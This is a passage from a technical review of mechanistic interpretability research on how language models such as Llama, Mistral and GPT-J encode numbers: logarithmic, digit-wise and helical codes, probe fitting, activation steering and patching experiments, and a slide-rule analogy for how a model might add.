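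The mixture can cause errors. In another experiment, the models were asked which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a required 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube, the one with the similar spelling, in 37% of such three-digit problems and 47% of five-digit ones. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 11% and 19%, and GPT-4o in 0.02% and 0.41%. GPT-4o's similarity ratings had depended heavily on spelling, so a strong effect of spelling on a model's ratings doesn't always lead to errors when it compares quantities.

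### Errors in single digits

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that a model's errors suggest that it encodes numbers digit by digit. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1000. Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If errors were unrelated to digits, only about one in ten would be a multiple of 10. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. For example, when the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, mostly with multiples of 10, on sums long enough to be difficult for it.

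Levy and Geva also had Llama 3 8B pick the larger of two numbers that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. Out of about 4,500 pairs for each digit, the model made 259 errors when the units differed (6%), 140 when the tens differed (3%) and 356 when the hundreds differed (8%). The hundreds produced the most errors, although on either an even or a logarithmic scale they should be by far the easiest, because those numbers are at least 100 apart.

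They argue that a value code would be too vulnerable to noise. If a model stored 120 as a single quantity and a calculation disturbed it by 1%, the model would wrongly answer about 121. In a digit code, the same disturbance is too small to turn any digit into the next one, so the model can recover the exact number. A model that relied only on a noisy value code should therefore often miss the right answer by a small amount, which Llama 3 8B doesn't do.

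This is a strong argument against a value code as the only code, but it doesn't exclude a value code that works together with a periodic component. Suppose a model estimates a sum as roughly 820 and separately computes that it ends in 3. It might then answer 823 when the right answer is 833. The error would be exactly 10, even though the model never stored a tens digit. An answer of 633 is harder to explain this way, because the model would have to get the last two digits right while underestimating the sum by 200.

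### Reading and editing the digits

Levy and Geva looked for the digits themselves. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number from 1 to 2000 on its own and recorded the activations at its last token. They fit the probes on 1,800 of the numbers and tested them on the other 200. For each digit, a circular probe uses two weighted sums of the activations to predict a point on a circle, and the angle of that point gives the digit. The circle is like the earlier one for last digits, but it has b places when the number is written in base b. A reading counted as correct only if every digit of the number was right.

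| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 13% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| 9 | 7% | 11% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| 2000 (the whole value) | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The averages leave out the earliest layers, where the models have yet to combine the tokens of longer numbers.

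In base 2000, a number up to 1999 has one digit, so the probe has to place the whole value on a single circle. Levy and Geva treat its failure as evidence against a value code, but this probe needs far more precision than the base-10 probe. The base-10 probe can be off by up to 18 degrees and still give the right digit, while the base-2000 probe can be off by only 0.09 degrees. The failures in bases 9 and 11 are better evidence, because those probes have about the same tolerance as the base-10 probe. The probe may have partly succeeded in base 5 because 5 divides 10, so the last decimal digit determines the last base-5 digit. The same is true of base 2, but the base-2 probe had to get up to eleven digits right at once.

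The finding is more surprising for Llama 3 8B than for Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B receives the digits one by one, but Llama 3 8B receives 375 as a single token, and nothing about that token marks it as containing a 7. The probes even worked to some extent on numbers written as words. They correctly identified 69% of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B's best layer, though they had not been fitted on any of these words.

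A circular probe for the tens digit could also succeed if the model placed numbers on a smooth circle that repeats every 100 numbers, without encoding the tens digit separately. Each number on such a circle is 3.6 degrees further round, so the ten numbers that share a tens digit span 32.4 degrees. If the probe centres each of these groups on the right mark, no number is more than 16.2 degrees off, which is within the tolerance of 18 degrees. With a little noise, a smooth circle would lead to misread tens digits in numbers that end in 0 or 9, such as 199 and 200, whereas a digit code would not make those numbers especially prone to error. A smooth circle could produce Mistral's perfect score in its best layer only if it had almost no noise, so a digit code seems more likely there.

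Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles. They gave it prompts like "375+0=" for every number from 0 to 999. At layer 3, they reversed the part of the number's activation along one digit's circle, which should move that digit by 5. Reversing the part for the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. They also multiplied the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number.

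The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time when the hundreds digit was edited, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half the answers were off by roughly one step in the edited digit. An edit along a linear probe's direction, adjusted to aim at a specific number, produced that number less than 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess.

So the circles do affect the answer, though most edits failed to produce the target answer even after a very large push. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3. A value code would interfere in this way, because it would still indicate 375 after the tens circle had been edited to indicate 325. The comparison with the linear edit is also less decisive than it looks, because editing a value code of limited precision could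 move the answer close to the target but rarely hit it exactly.

### Which findings conflict

The clearest conflict is between even and logarithmic spacing. The evidence favours logarithmic spacing for the main variation in the activations, most directly through the distances Cacioli measured. A linear probe for n can still succeed on such activations, because it may use directions that contribute little to the overall distance between them.

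The log code and the digit code conflict only if each is supposed to be the whole representation. Suppose a model stores a number below 1000 as w·ln n, where w sets the weight of the logarithm, plus a circle of radius 1 for each of its three digits. The squared distances are then

- from 199 to 109: 0.36w² + 0.38
- from 199 to 200: 0.00003w² + 1.15

With w = 1, 199 is nearer to 109 than to 200, as a digit code predicts, but with w = 2 it is nearer to 200. In both cases, the logarithm contributes most of the distance between numbers that are far apart. Even with w = 1, it separates 1 from 999 by 6.9, while the three circles together can separate two numbers by at most 3.5. In the same model, a study of widely spaced round numbers would therefore find a log scale, and a study of individual digits would find circles.

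Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared several shapes on the same activations in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B. They fitted lines, circles, helices and more complex shapes to quantities such as the operands, the answer and its digits at the final "=" of two-digit additions and multiplications. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was either a helix whose radius changes with the number or a combination of two circles. The candidates did not include a logarithmic scale.

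Kumar and colleagues also found that the shape fitted to one quantity often comes from related quantities. They removed these related quantities from the activations, such as the operands' digits when studying the answer's last digit, and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the original shape did not get stronger, and they classified these shapes as inherited from the related quantities. The apparent scale of a sum may therefore come from the scales of its operands.

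For single numbers, the pairs with 199 would show how much weight each part has. Marjieh and colleagues' ratings include these pairs, but the ratings also depend on how the model interprets the word "similar". Cacioli's method would measure the distances directly if someone ran it on every integer from 0 to 999 instead of on 26 mostly round numbers.

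## Whether the model uses the linear code

A probe can find an operand's size in the activations even if the model never uses that information to calculate. Pushing the activations along a direction often makes a model's answer larger or smaller, but rarely by a predictable amount. The most exact effects so far come from replacing single digits.

### Why a readable quantity may go unused

Each attention head and neuron responds only to certain directions in the residual stream. Many other directions also carry information about a number's size, because size is correlated with the number's length, its digits and whatever the model has computed from them. A probe uses any direction that improves its prediction, whether or not a later layer responds to it.

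The way researchers fit a probe can make this worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, split the activations into principal components and work out how much weight a ridge probe gives to each one. With N prompts and a penalty λ, the weight is

w = C / (σ² + λ/N)

where C is the covariance between the component and the target, and σ² is the component's variance. Even if a component has nothing to do with the target, its covariance in a finite sample won't be exactly zero. It will typically be around σσ_f/√N, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, the weight is then about σ_f/(σ√N), so the less a component varies, the more weight it gets. A penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor above λ/N.

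Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B uses a linear code for birth years. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and recorded the layer 8 activations at the end of the name. They then took pairs of people, replaced the part of one person's activation along a chosen direction with the other's, and checked whether the model then predicted the other person's decade. With no replacement, the mean squared error was 13.7 (in squared decades). It was still 13.7 when they used the direction of a probe fitted without a penalty, though this probe fitted the birth years best. A probe with λ = 10,000, the penalty they selected because it steered best, reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained directly to make the replacement work reduced it to 6.4.

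So the best single direction removed only about half the error, though part of the rest probably comes from people whose birth years the model doesn't know. Testing the probes on new people would have exposed the bad probe here, because its predictions became much worse. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the probe without a penalty also predicted better on new data, and steering with it still had almost no effect.

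This matters for the number probes because Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.1, which is 100,000 times smaller than the penalty that worked best for birth years. The best penalty depends on the scale of the activations, so a value that suits one model may not suit another. Still, their probes may have put much of their weight on directions the model doesn't use.

A second problem is that even noise-free probe weights can point in a different direction from the one in which activations move as the number changes. In the earlier example of an activation (n + c, c), the probe's weights were (1, −1), but the direction of movement was (1, 0). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a standard conversion, multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. If n and c are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1, the matrix has the rows (5, 1) and (1,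 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (4, 0), which points in the direction of movement. A ridge probe with a very large penalty ends up pointing the same way, because its weights become proportional to the covariance between the activations and n. In Llama 2 7B, however, steering got worse again when Emneby and colleagues raised the penalty past its best value.

The results for carries are similar. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe could detect an incoming carry in arithmetic problems, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction, at one token and one layer, had no clear advantage over pushing them equally far along random directions. The carry may still affect the answer through other directions, or through several layers at once.

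### Pushing Mistral 7B towards larger answers

Zhu and colleagues ran their steering experiment on 1,000 sums of four-digit numbers, most of which Mistral 7B can solve. They pushed the model's activations along the direction of the probe for its own answer, at every new token and in several consecutive layers. Pushing in layers 14 to 19 worked best, making the answer larger in 73% of cases. With five layers instead of six, the best rate was 70%. They found that the push had to cover enough layers, possibly because the remaining layers partly undo its effect.

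They compared this with two baselines. One pushed equally far along the activation's own direction, which makes the vector longer without turning it, and the other added a random vector. They give both results only in a plot, but state that the probe's direction beat the first baseline by a large margin. When they reversed the push and counted smaller answers as successes, the success rates followed a similar pattern across layers. This is useful evidence because we wouldn't expect a push that merely disrupted the calculation to favour larger answers in one direction and smaller answers in the other.

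The effect of a push depends heavily on the layer. Mistral 7B normally answers 2936+3519 correctly with 6455. The same push produced a meaningless string of characters in layers 0 to 5, changed the answer to 12515 in layers 14 to 19, and did not change the answer in layers 25 to 30.

That example also suggests another explanation for the 73%. As calculated earlier, the digit count alone accounts for almost all the variation that Zhu and colleagues' answer probes had to predict. If they used the same probes for steering, the direction may mainly represent how many digits the answer has. An extra digit always makes the answer larger, so steering that only lengthened answers would always count as a success. Fitting the probe only to four-digit answers, and counting only answers that keep their length, would separate the effect on length from the effect on value.

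Zhu and colleagues also tried choosing the length of the push so that the probe's reading would change by a set amount, but the model still gave its original answer. They suspect that a straight push moves the activation out of the region where activations normally lie, and that one would have to rotate it instead.

The formula for the probe's weights suggests a simpler reason. Changing the probe's reading by y requires moving the activation a distance of y/|w| along the probe's direction. If noise has inflated the weights, this movement is very short, and most of it is in directions that the model ignores. Whatever the reason, this experiment did not show that the answer is steerable in the sense defined earlier.

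### Replacing one digit at a time

Zhu and colleagues get much more exact results when they replace whole vectors. The table gives the full results of the experiment described earlier, in which they patched digits of 9999 into 5678+1234 in layer 8 of Mistral 7B.

| Digit replaced | Answer | Equivalent sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678+1234 | 0 |
| 5 by 9 | 10912 | 9678+1234 | +4000 |
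| 6 by 9 | 7212 | 5978+1234 | +300 |
| 7 by 9 | 6932 | 5698+1234 | +20 |
| 8 by 9 | 6913 | 5679+1234 | +1 |
| Whole number | 11233 | 9999+1234 | +4321 |

Each replacement changes the answer by exactly what that digit is worth, and the four changes add up to the change for the whole number.

This would be surprising if the model took the operand from a single value code. Probes can read the approximate value of a whole number at its last digit, so the vector at the last 9 of 9999 contains a value near 9999. If Mistral 7B used that value, replacing the vector at the 8 with this one should have given an answer close to 11233, but it gave 6913. The new vector at the 7 contains the value of the first three digits, 999, but again only one digit changed.

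The precision of the effect also points to a digit code. The linear probes were off by more than 1% in over half of cases. For 5678, that is an error of more than 56, which is too large to distinguish it from 5679, but the model distinguished the two numbers well.

Mistral 7B processes a number from left to right, so the vector at each digit can't depend on how many digits follow. In a four-digit number that starts with 5, the vector at the 5 can mark the digit as a 5 and as the first of the number, but not as 5000. The model therefore can't store each digit's full value at its own position and add these values up afterwards. A later position has to combine the digit with its place value.

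The table doesn't rule out a value code after layer 8. Later layers could still use the four digits to compute an approximate size for the operand or the sum, which might be enough to estimate the range of the answer. Zhu and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit. Replacing the vector at the last digit had a larger effect in early layers than they expected, and they don't know why. It may mean that this vector sometimes affects more than its own digit.

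In the same experiment, some readable information had almost no effect. A probe can recover the first operand's value at the words that follow it, such as "and", yet replacing the vectors at these words barely changed the answer. (Replacing the vectors at words before the operand couldn't change the answer, because the model hasn't processed the operand yet and the vectors are identical.) Extra copies of the number elsewhere are unlikely to explain this. If they did, the unchanged copies at these words should also have weakened the effect of replacing a digit, but each digit had its full effect.

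The last token of the prompt is an exception. Replacing the vector there has little effect before layer 14 and a large effect after layer 20, while the reverse is true for vectors at the operands' digits. The information needed for the answer therefore reaches the last token between these layers, which is also where steering worked best. The evidence for a usable code of the answer's size comes from this token.

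### Birth years, populations and their side effects

When a model recalls a number instead of reading it in the prompt, it has no digits to copy. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, studied such numbers in Llama 2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. They asked the models for birth years, death years, populations, elevations, latitudes and longitudes, using 1,000 well-known people or places per property and questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?"

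Heinzerling and Inui recorded the activation at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They used partial least squares to find a few directions along which the activations vary with the number in the model's answer. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. The R² was 0.43 for elevation and at least 0.79 for the other properties. They then pushed the activations of 100 new names per property along one direction at a time, in 80 steps that covered the range they had observed. They applied the push at five layers and up to four tokens around the name.

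Llama 2 13B correctly gives 1902 as Popper's birth year. Pushing upwards along the first direction produced 1929, 1932 and then 1941. Pushing downwards produced 1887 and 1882, but further steps gave 1619, 1888 and then 1815. As with the probes, the best direction for prediction wasn't the best for steering. The first direction was the most strongly related to birth years across the data, but the fifth moved the answer from 1880 up to 2012 without any reversals.

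Heinzerling and Inui measured the effect with a rank correlation between the size of the push and the number in the answer. For Llama 2 13B, the correlation was 0.84 for birth years, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was among the easiest properties to steer, even though it had been by far the hardest to predict. Longitude is a special case because it wraps around at 180 degrees.

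A high rank correlation shows only that the answers go up and down in the right order. For Zittau, a German town, the correlation was 0.98. The model first gave a population of 40,000, which rose to 10 million after one small step up, then to 1.3 billion and finally to 7.5 billion. The full push downwards gave 12,000. The largest push upwards therefore multiplied the answer by 187,500, while an equal push downwards divided it by only 3.3. A value code would add the same amount at each step, and a log code would multiply by the same factor, so neither predicts this pattern. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the plateaus come partly from numbers common in the training text, such as the populations of China and the world.

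The pushes also changed answers about other properties. A push along the birth-year direction moved the answers about death years with a rank correlation of 0.68. Averaged over all properties, the correlation in Llama 2 13B was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In Llama 2 7B it was 0.65 and 0.53, so the pushes were hardly specific to the intended property. Some side effects are reasonable, because people born later usually die later, but such links don't explain effects this large between most pairs of properties. Heinzerling and Inui propose that the smaller model shares one general direction from small to large across properties and converts it into years or metres depending on the question. Such a direction would also be convenient for estimating the size of a sum, but they did not test arithmetic.

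Emneby and colleagues chose birth years for their experiment because this work had already shown that a usable direction exists, so if a probe failed to steer the model, the problem had to be the probe.

### Four claims about a number's shape

The most detailed test of whether models use the geometry of numbers in arithmetic comes from Kumar and colleagues, whose comparison of shapes came up earlier. They separate four claims about a quantity:

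1. *Decodable*: the average activation differs between values of the quantity by more than chance.
2. *Shape*: these activations lie on a particular curve.
3. *Ownership*: the curve belongs to this quantity and doesn't come from a related one.
4. *Causal use*: the model's output depends on the directions the curve occupies.

The tests cover 108 quantities in two-digit addition and multiplication, including the operands, their digits, the carries and the answer. Each quantity is tested at five layers in each of three models, GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B. One quantity at one layer of one model is called a cell, so there are 1,620 cells. Every test was run on three versions of the activations: the originals, activations without the direction that directly raises the logit of the answer, and activations scaled to the same length. The counts for shape, ownership and use combine all three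 versions.

In the original activations, 1,445 of the 1,620 cells (89%) were decodable. Most of the others had too few correctly solved problems to be tested, and only 20 failed the test. Decodability therefore hardly distinguishes between quantities here. The directions for different quantities also overlapped heavily. In 78% to 91% of pairs, depending on the model and the task, they were closer together than expected by chance.

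### Ribbons, tori and the missing line

Kumar and colleagues compared shapes by calculating how probable the activations are under each one, averaged over the ways it could be stretched and turned. To qualify, a shape had to make the activations about 150 times as probable as a smooth cubic curve did. The ribbon and the torus won most often.

A ribbon places the number n at

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T, s, s·cos 2πn/T, s·sin 2πn/T)

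or at a stretched or rotated version of this, where s is n rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first three entries form a helix, and the last two make its radius grow or shrink as n increases. A torus combines two circles with different periods, such as 10 and 5, and has no entry that grows with n. In the original activations, the ribbon fit the sum a + b best in all three models. For the last digit of a sum, the torus won in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but the ribbon won in Llama 3.1 8B.

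The plain line never came first in 1,457 comparisons, even where the evidence was weak. This is good evidence against a straight encoding of these quantities at the final "=", but it doesn't show that size plays a small part, because the ribbon contains the line as its third entry. The comparison is also so sensitive that, with thousands of problems per cell, even a faint periodic component could make a line lose. Among the main quantities, winners with strong support typically beat the cubic curve by more than 10,000 on a logarithmic scale where 5 was enough.

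### Why most shapes count as inherited

Kumar and colleagues classified 81% of the shapes as inherited. They counted a shape as owned only if its advantage over the cubic curve increased after they removed the directions of related quantities, and 253 of the 1,330 shapes passed this test. They had listed related quantities in advance for 46 of the 108 quantities.

| Quantity | Shapes tested | Owned | Passed all four tests |
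|---|---|---|---|
| Operands | 124 | 25 | 17 |
| Larger or smaller operand, their difference | 252 | 108 | 10 |
| Digits of the operands | 298 | 33 | 2 |
| Sums within one column | 331 | 79 | 14 |
| Products of two digits | 98 | 5 | 3 |
| The sum a + b | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Digits of the answer | 129 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries | 88 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for the answer's digits result more from the method than from the models. In 23×17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3×7 = 21. The average activation for all problems whose answers end in 1 is therefore a weighted average of the average activations for digit products such as 1, 21 and 81. Even if a model had a separate direction for the answer's last digit, the averages for the digit products would also vary along it, so removing the digit products' directions would remove that direction too. Kumar and colleagues expect this outcome for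 their example and acknowledge that the test can wrongly classify a shape as inherited.

The same problem affects a linear code for a sum, though the paper doesn't discuss this case. Suppose the activation is h₀ + (a + b)v. Averaged over all values of b, the activation for a given a is h₀ + (a + b̄)v, where b̄ is the average of b. This average changes along v as a changes, so v counts as a direction for a and is removed with the operands' directions. The test would therefore remove a perfect value code for the sum even if the model used it.

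The result for the operands is more informative because the only related quantities are the operand's own two digits. An owned shape here means that the activations contain structure for the whole number that the directions for its digits don't account for. This happened in 25 operand cells, a fifth of the total, and 17 of the 25 passed every test.

### What happens when the shape is removed

To test whether the models use the directions that the probe had found, Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the activation along all of those directions with its average over all problems. They then did the same for only the directions that the shape occupies, of which there are at most five. Across the 1,330 cells, accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points in the first test and 7.7 in the second. The shape's directions thus accounted for 61% of the effect, ranging from 32% for addition in Llama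 3.1 8B to 70% for addition in GPT-J.

For addition, removing a shape's directions for one of the main quantities did the most damage in the middle layers. It lowered performance by an average of 39 points in layer 14 of GPT-J, and in layer 16 by 16 points in Pythia-6.9B and 13 in Llama 3.1 8B. In layer 4, it had almost no effect in any of the models. Kumar and colleagues also inserted the corresponding part of another problem's activation, and the logit of that problem's answer rose.

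Owned shapes were no more likely to affect the answer than inherited ones. In 41% of owned cells and 42% of inherited ones, removing the directions changed the correct answer's logit by at least 0.5 more than removing random directions did.

Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests. They come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity, since the same combination can pass in several versions of the activations. One of these combinations is the sum of the two tens digits in layer 20 of GPT-J. The ribbon for this sum became clearer when Kumar and colleagues removed the directions for the separate digits, and accuracy fell by 35.5 points when they removed the ribbon's own directions.

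The low total partly reflects strict standards. A shape had to win its comparison under several checks of stability and accuracy, which happened in only 419 of the 1,330 cells. Many of those then failed the ownership test, which is biased against quantities that depend on others. The total therefore doesn't show that models use only 3% of the structure that probes find.

Kumar and colleagues list several other limits. They used one prompt, three base models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, and only problems with single-token answers that the model solved correctly. They intervened only at the final "=", so their results don't show how the model processes the operands earlier. The random directions they used for comparison contain very little of the variation in the activations, so removing them does little harm in any case. The comparison also can't rule out that an intervention activates a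 pathway the model doesn't normally use.

The main gap in the evidence for a value code is that these experiments always removed or inserted the whole shape. The accuracy lost by removing a ribbon could come from its linear part, its circle or both. A more specific test could start from a sum of 95 and change only the entries that contain s to their values for 45. With a period of 10, the circle is the same for both numbers, so the edited activation would be a normal one for 45. If the model then answered 45, the linear part would be controlling the size of the answer.

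## What a slide rule does, and what a linear code could compute

Even if the linear part of a representation controls the size of an answer, a model would still need a way to turn the sizes of two operands into the size of their sum, and then turn that size into a specific token. A slide rule solves the same problem with lengths.

### The instrument

The simplest slide rule is a pair of ordinary rulers. To add 5 and 3, the user places the start of the upper ruler at the 5 on the lower ruler, finds the 3 on the upper ruler and reads the 8 beneath it. Cohen (1999) points out in *Learning from Slide Rules* that the user doesn't need to be able to add or even count. He calls a slide rule an analog computer because it converts numbers into physical quantities, combines them and converts the result back into a number.

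Rulers have a limited length, so the user sometimes has to rescale the numbers. In an example from the University of California, Santa Barbara, the user wants to add 15 and 5, but the ruler doesn't reach 15. The user divides both numbers by 10, adds 1.5 and 0.5 on the rulers to get 2, and multiplies that by 10 to get 20.

Most slide rules have logarithmic scales. Sliding one scale along another multiplies numbers, because log(xy) = log x + log y. A standard scale is 25 cm long and runs from 1 to 10, with each number x marked 25·log₁₀ x cm from the left end. The 2 is at 7.526 cm and the 3 is at 11.928 cm. These lengths add up to 19.454 cm, which is the position of the 6. Sliding these scales doesn't add numbers, so people usually did additions in their heads or on paper.

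The marks on such a scale typically give two significant digits, and the user estimates the third. Misreading the position by 0.1 mm changes the number by about 0.1%, whether it is near 2 or near 9. The scale also doesn't show where the decimal point goes. For 36×59 it shows about 2.12, which could mean 21.2, 212 or 2120. The user can tell that it means 2120 from a rough calculation, such as 40×60 = 2400, and the exact product is 2124.

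The slide rule is only an analogy for a language model, but one can test it by looking for each of Cohen's three steps in the model. A value code or a log code would convert numbers into positions, attention could combine the positions, and the logits could convert the result back into a number. The calculations below use the definitions given earlier to derive what such codes would allow, and are not findings about any model.

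### Adding with attention

In "36+59=", suppose an attention head at the "=" gives half its weight to each operand. If both operands have the same value code, their vectors are h₀ + 36v and h₀ + 59v. The head averages them and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix M, so it adds this to the vector at the "=":

M(h₀ + 47.5v) = Mh₀ + 47.5·Mv

For operands a and b, the result moves along the direction Mv in proportion to (a + b)/2, so it is a value code for the sum. M can include a scaling that cancels the factor of two. This requires no neurons or table of digit sums.

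Adding two numbers by doubling their average requires equal weights on both operands. For 36+59, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give an average of 45.2, which doubles to 90.4 instead of 95. For 59+36, the same weights give 99.6. A model could avoid this problem by using two heads, one for each operand.

The same operation on log codes multiplies. Adding log₂ 36 = 5.17 and log₂ 59 = 5.88 gives 11.05, which is the logarithm of 2124. The logarithm of a sum is

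log₂(a + b) = log₂ a + log₂(1 + b/a)

For 36 + 59, the second term is 1.40, and log₂ 36 + 1.40 = 5.17 + 1.40 = 6.57 = log₂ 95. No weighted sum of log₂ a and log₂ b produces this term exactly. Zecchini Leonelli and Carl Friedrich Gauss worked on the term in the early 1800s so that people who calculated with logarithms could add without converting back to ordinary numbers.

People used tables for this. If d is log₂ b − log₂ a, the term equals log₂(1 + 2^d). It is close to 0 when b is much smaller than a, exactly 1 when they are equal, and close to d when b is much larger. This curve has a single smooth bend, so a few neurons in a model could approximate it.

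Attention alone can also get close if the operands are of similar size. When d is near 0, the term is roughly 1 + d/2, which gives

log₂(a + b) ≈ 1 + (log₂ a + log₂ b)/2

The right-hand side is the average of the two log codes plus a constant. The estimate it gives is too low unless the operands are equal, and it gets much worse as they move apart. It gives 92 for 36+59, but only 42 for 5+90. The evidence for a logarithmic scale is compatible with estimating sums this way, but a model that did so without neurons would make large errors whenever one operand was much larger than the other.

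### Turning a position into a token

At its last step, a model scores every candidate token with a weighted sum. Suppose the final vector has one entry x, the model's estimate of the answer, and another entry that is always 1. If the token for n has the weights 2n and −n², its score is

2nx − n² = x² − (x − n)²

The term x² is the same for all candidates, so the number nearest to x gets the highest score. With x = 95.3, the scores of 94, 95 and 96 are 9080.4, 9082.0 and 9081.6, so the model answers 95. A linear readout can therefore turn a single quantity into the right token.

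Rounding the estimate to the nearest integer gives the correct sum only if the error is below 0.5. If the sum is 95, an estimate of 95.6 would round to 96. For sums near 999, an error of 0.5 is about 0.05%, half the error caused by a 0.1 mm misreading on a slide rule. The probes that Zhu and colleagues fitted to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B had typical errors above 1.5% for each operand. If the two operands are similar in size and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, leaving about 1.1% in the sum. Even a 1% error would limit this method to sums below about 50. The models may have more precise estimates than the probes' estimates, but they would need to be many times more precise for sums near 999.

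Large numbers cause a second difficulty. When x is 999, the token for 999 scores 998,001, and its neighbours score only 1 less. The model would have to compute scores of nearly a million accurately enough to preserve that gap. Shrinking all the scores would shrink the gap by the same factor.

### Refining an estimate with the last digit

An estimate that is too rough to give the answer directly may still be good enough to choose among a few candidates. If the estimate is 92 and the answer must end in 5, the nearest candidate is 95. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. If the true answer is 95 but the estimate is 89, the nearest candidate is 85, which is 10 too low.

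A slide rule's user can do the same. For 36×59, the user might read about 2120 from the scale. The last digit must be 4, because 6×9 = 54, and the nearest number to 2120 that ends in 4 is 2124, the exact product. If the user had misread the scale as 2130, the same method would have given 2134.

A model could combine the two pieces of information by adding their contributions to the logit of each number n. The estimate x contributes −(x − n)², which falls off on both sides of x. A circle code for a last digit of 5 contributes a wave, such as 50·cos(2π(n − 5)/10), that peaks at every number ending in 5. The table shows the totals for two estimates.

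| Candidate | From the last digit | Total if the estimate is 92 | Total if the estimate is 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 40.5 | −23.5 | 15.5 |
| 85 | 50 | 1 | **34** |
| 86 | 40.5 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 94 | 40.5 | 36.5 | 15.5 |
| 95 | 50 | **41** | 14 |
| 96 | 40.5 | 24.5 | −8.5 |

The two contributions must be balanced. If the wave had a height of 20 instead of 50, 94 would score higher than 95 even with an estimate of 92.

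The largest sum this method can handle depends on how many final digits the model gets exactly right. If the estimate is off by at most 1%, an exact last digit is enough for sums up to about 500, and two exact final digits are enough for sums up to about 5000. If 1% is only the typical error and the errors follow a bell curve, a model with only the last digit would get about a third of sums near 500 wrong. It would get at least 95% right only for sums below about 250.

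These limits apply to models that write the answer as a single token. Mistral 7B writes one digit at a time, so an estimate can help it choose the first digit. For 5678+1234, an estimate within 1% lies between 6843 and 6981, which determines the first digit but not the second. For 4999+5001, it lies between 9900 and 10100, which doesn't determine the first digit or the number of digits.

Finding the last digit is a separate problem. A circle code needs a rotation instead of the addition above, because averaging two points on a circle doesn't add their angles. Researchers at Anthropic have traced a circuit for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku that combines a rough estimate with a last digit.

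### A small transformer that may calculate in "value space"

*Arithmetic with Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2023) gives the closest published account of slide-rule arithmetic. It proposes that a language model maps the tokens of each operand to a value, computes the value of the result, and then maps that value back to tokens. Cohen's analog computer uses the same three steps. For the middle step, Maltoni and Ferrara think the model learns a smooth function from examples, as in statistical regression, rather than doing column addition.

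They tested this by training a small transformer, with 701,000 parameters, from scratch to add or multiply numbers from 0 to 127. The model received each number as seven binary digits, lowest first, and wrote its answer in the same order. Binary addition is a demanding test for a model that works with smooth functions, because a small change in value can change every digit. For example, 126+1 is 01111111 in binary, but 127+1 is 10000000.

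Maltoni and Ferrara trained the model on three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs of operands, and it solved nearly all the rest. Addition took under 50 passes through the training data and multiplication about 250. When they replaced the answers with random digits, which the model could only memorise, it had learned 87.8% of the training examples after 1,000 passes. This is good evidence that the model wasn't simply memorising answers, but it doesn't favour either method of calculating them.

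To separate the two methods, they trained new models without a selected quarter of the pairs. The missing pairs had similar binary digits in one version and similar values in the other, with both operands between 32 and 95. Regression usually works badly in regions without training data, so a gap in the values should do more harm if the model calculates with values. They repeated this with nanoGPT, a small model with the same general design as current language models.

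| Model and task | Missing pairs have similar digits | Missing pairs have similar values |
|---|---|---|
| First model, addition | 100% | 93.7% |
| First model, multiplication | 97.5% | 94.3% |
| nanoGPT, addition | 100% | 82.0% |
| nanoGPT, multiplication | 99.9% | 80.6% |

The figures, which are accuracies on the missing pairs, fit the prediction. But removing a range of values also removes combinations of digits. In binary, the numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those that start with 01 or 10. Without these pairs, the training data has no examples of four of the sixteen combinations of the operands' two leading digits. The other gap leaves some examples of every such combination. A model that used several digits at once could therefore also do worse on the value gap, even if it didn't represent values at all.

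Maltoni and Ferrara then gave the first model sums of the form A+A and measured how far apart its activations for different sums were. The decoder, which produces the answer, has six layers. In the first and last, these distances mostly followed the number of binary digits that differ, with correlations of about 0.96. In the third, they followed the difference in value more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.61 for the digits. Because the answer is always 2A, the result doesn't show whether the third layer represents an operand or the sum.

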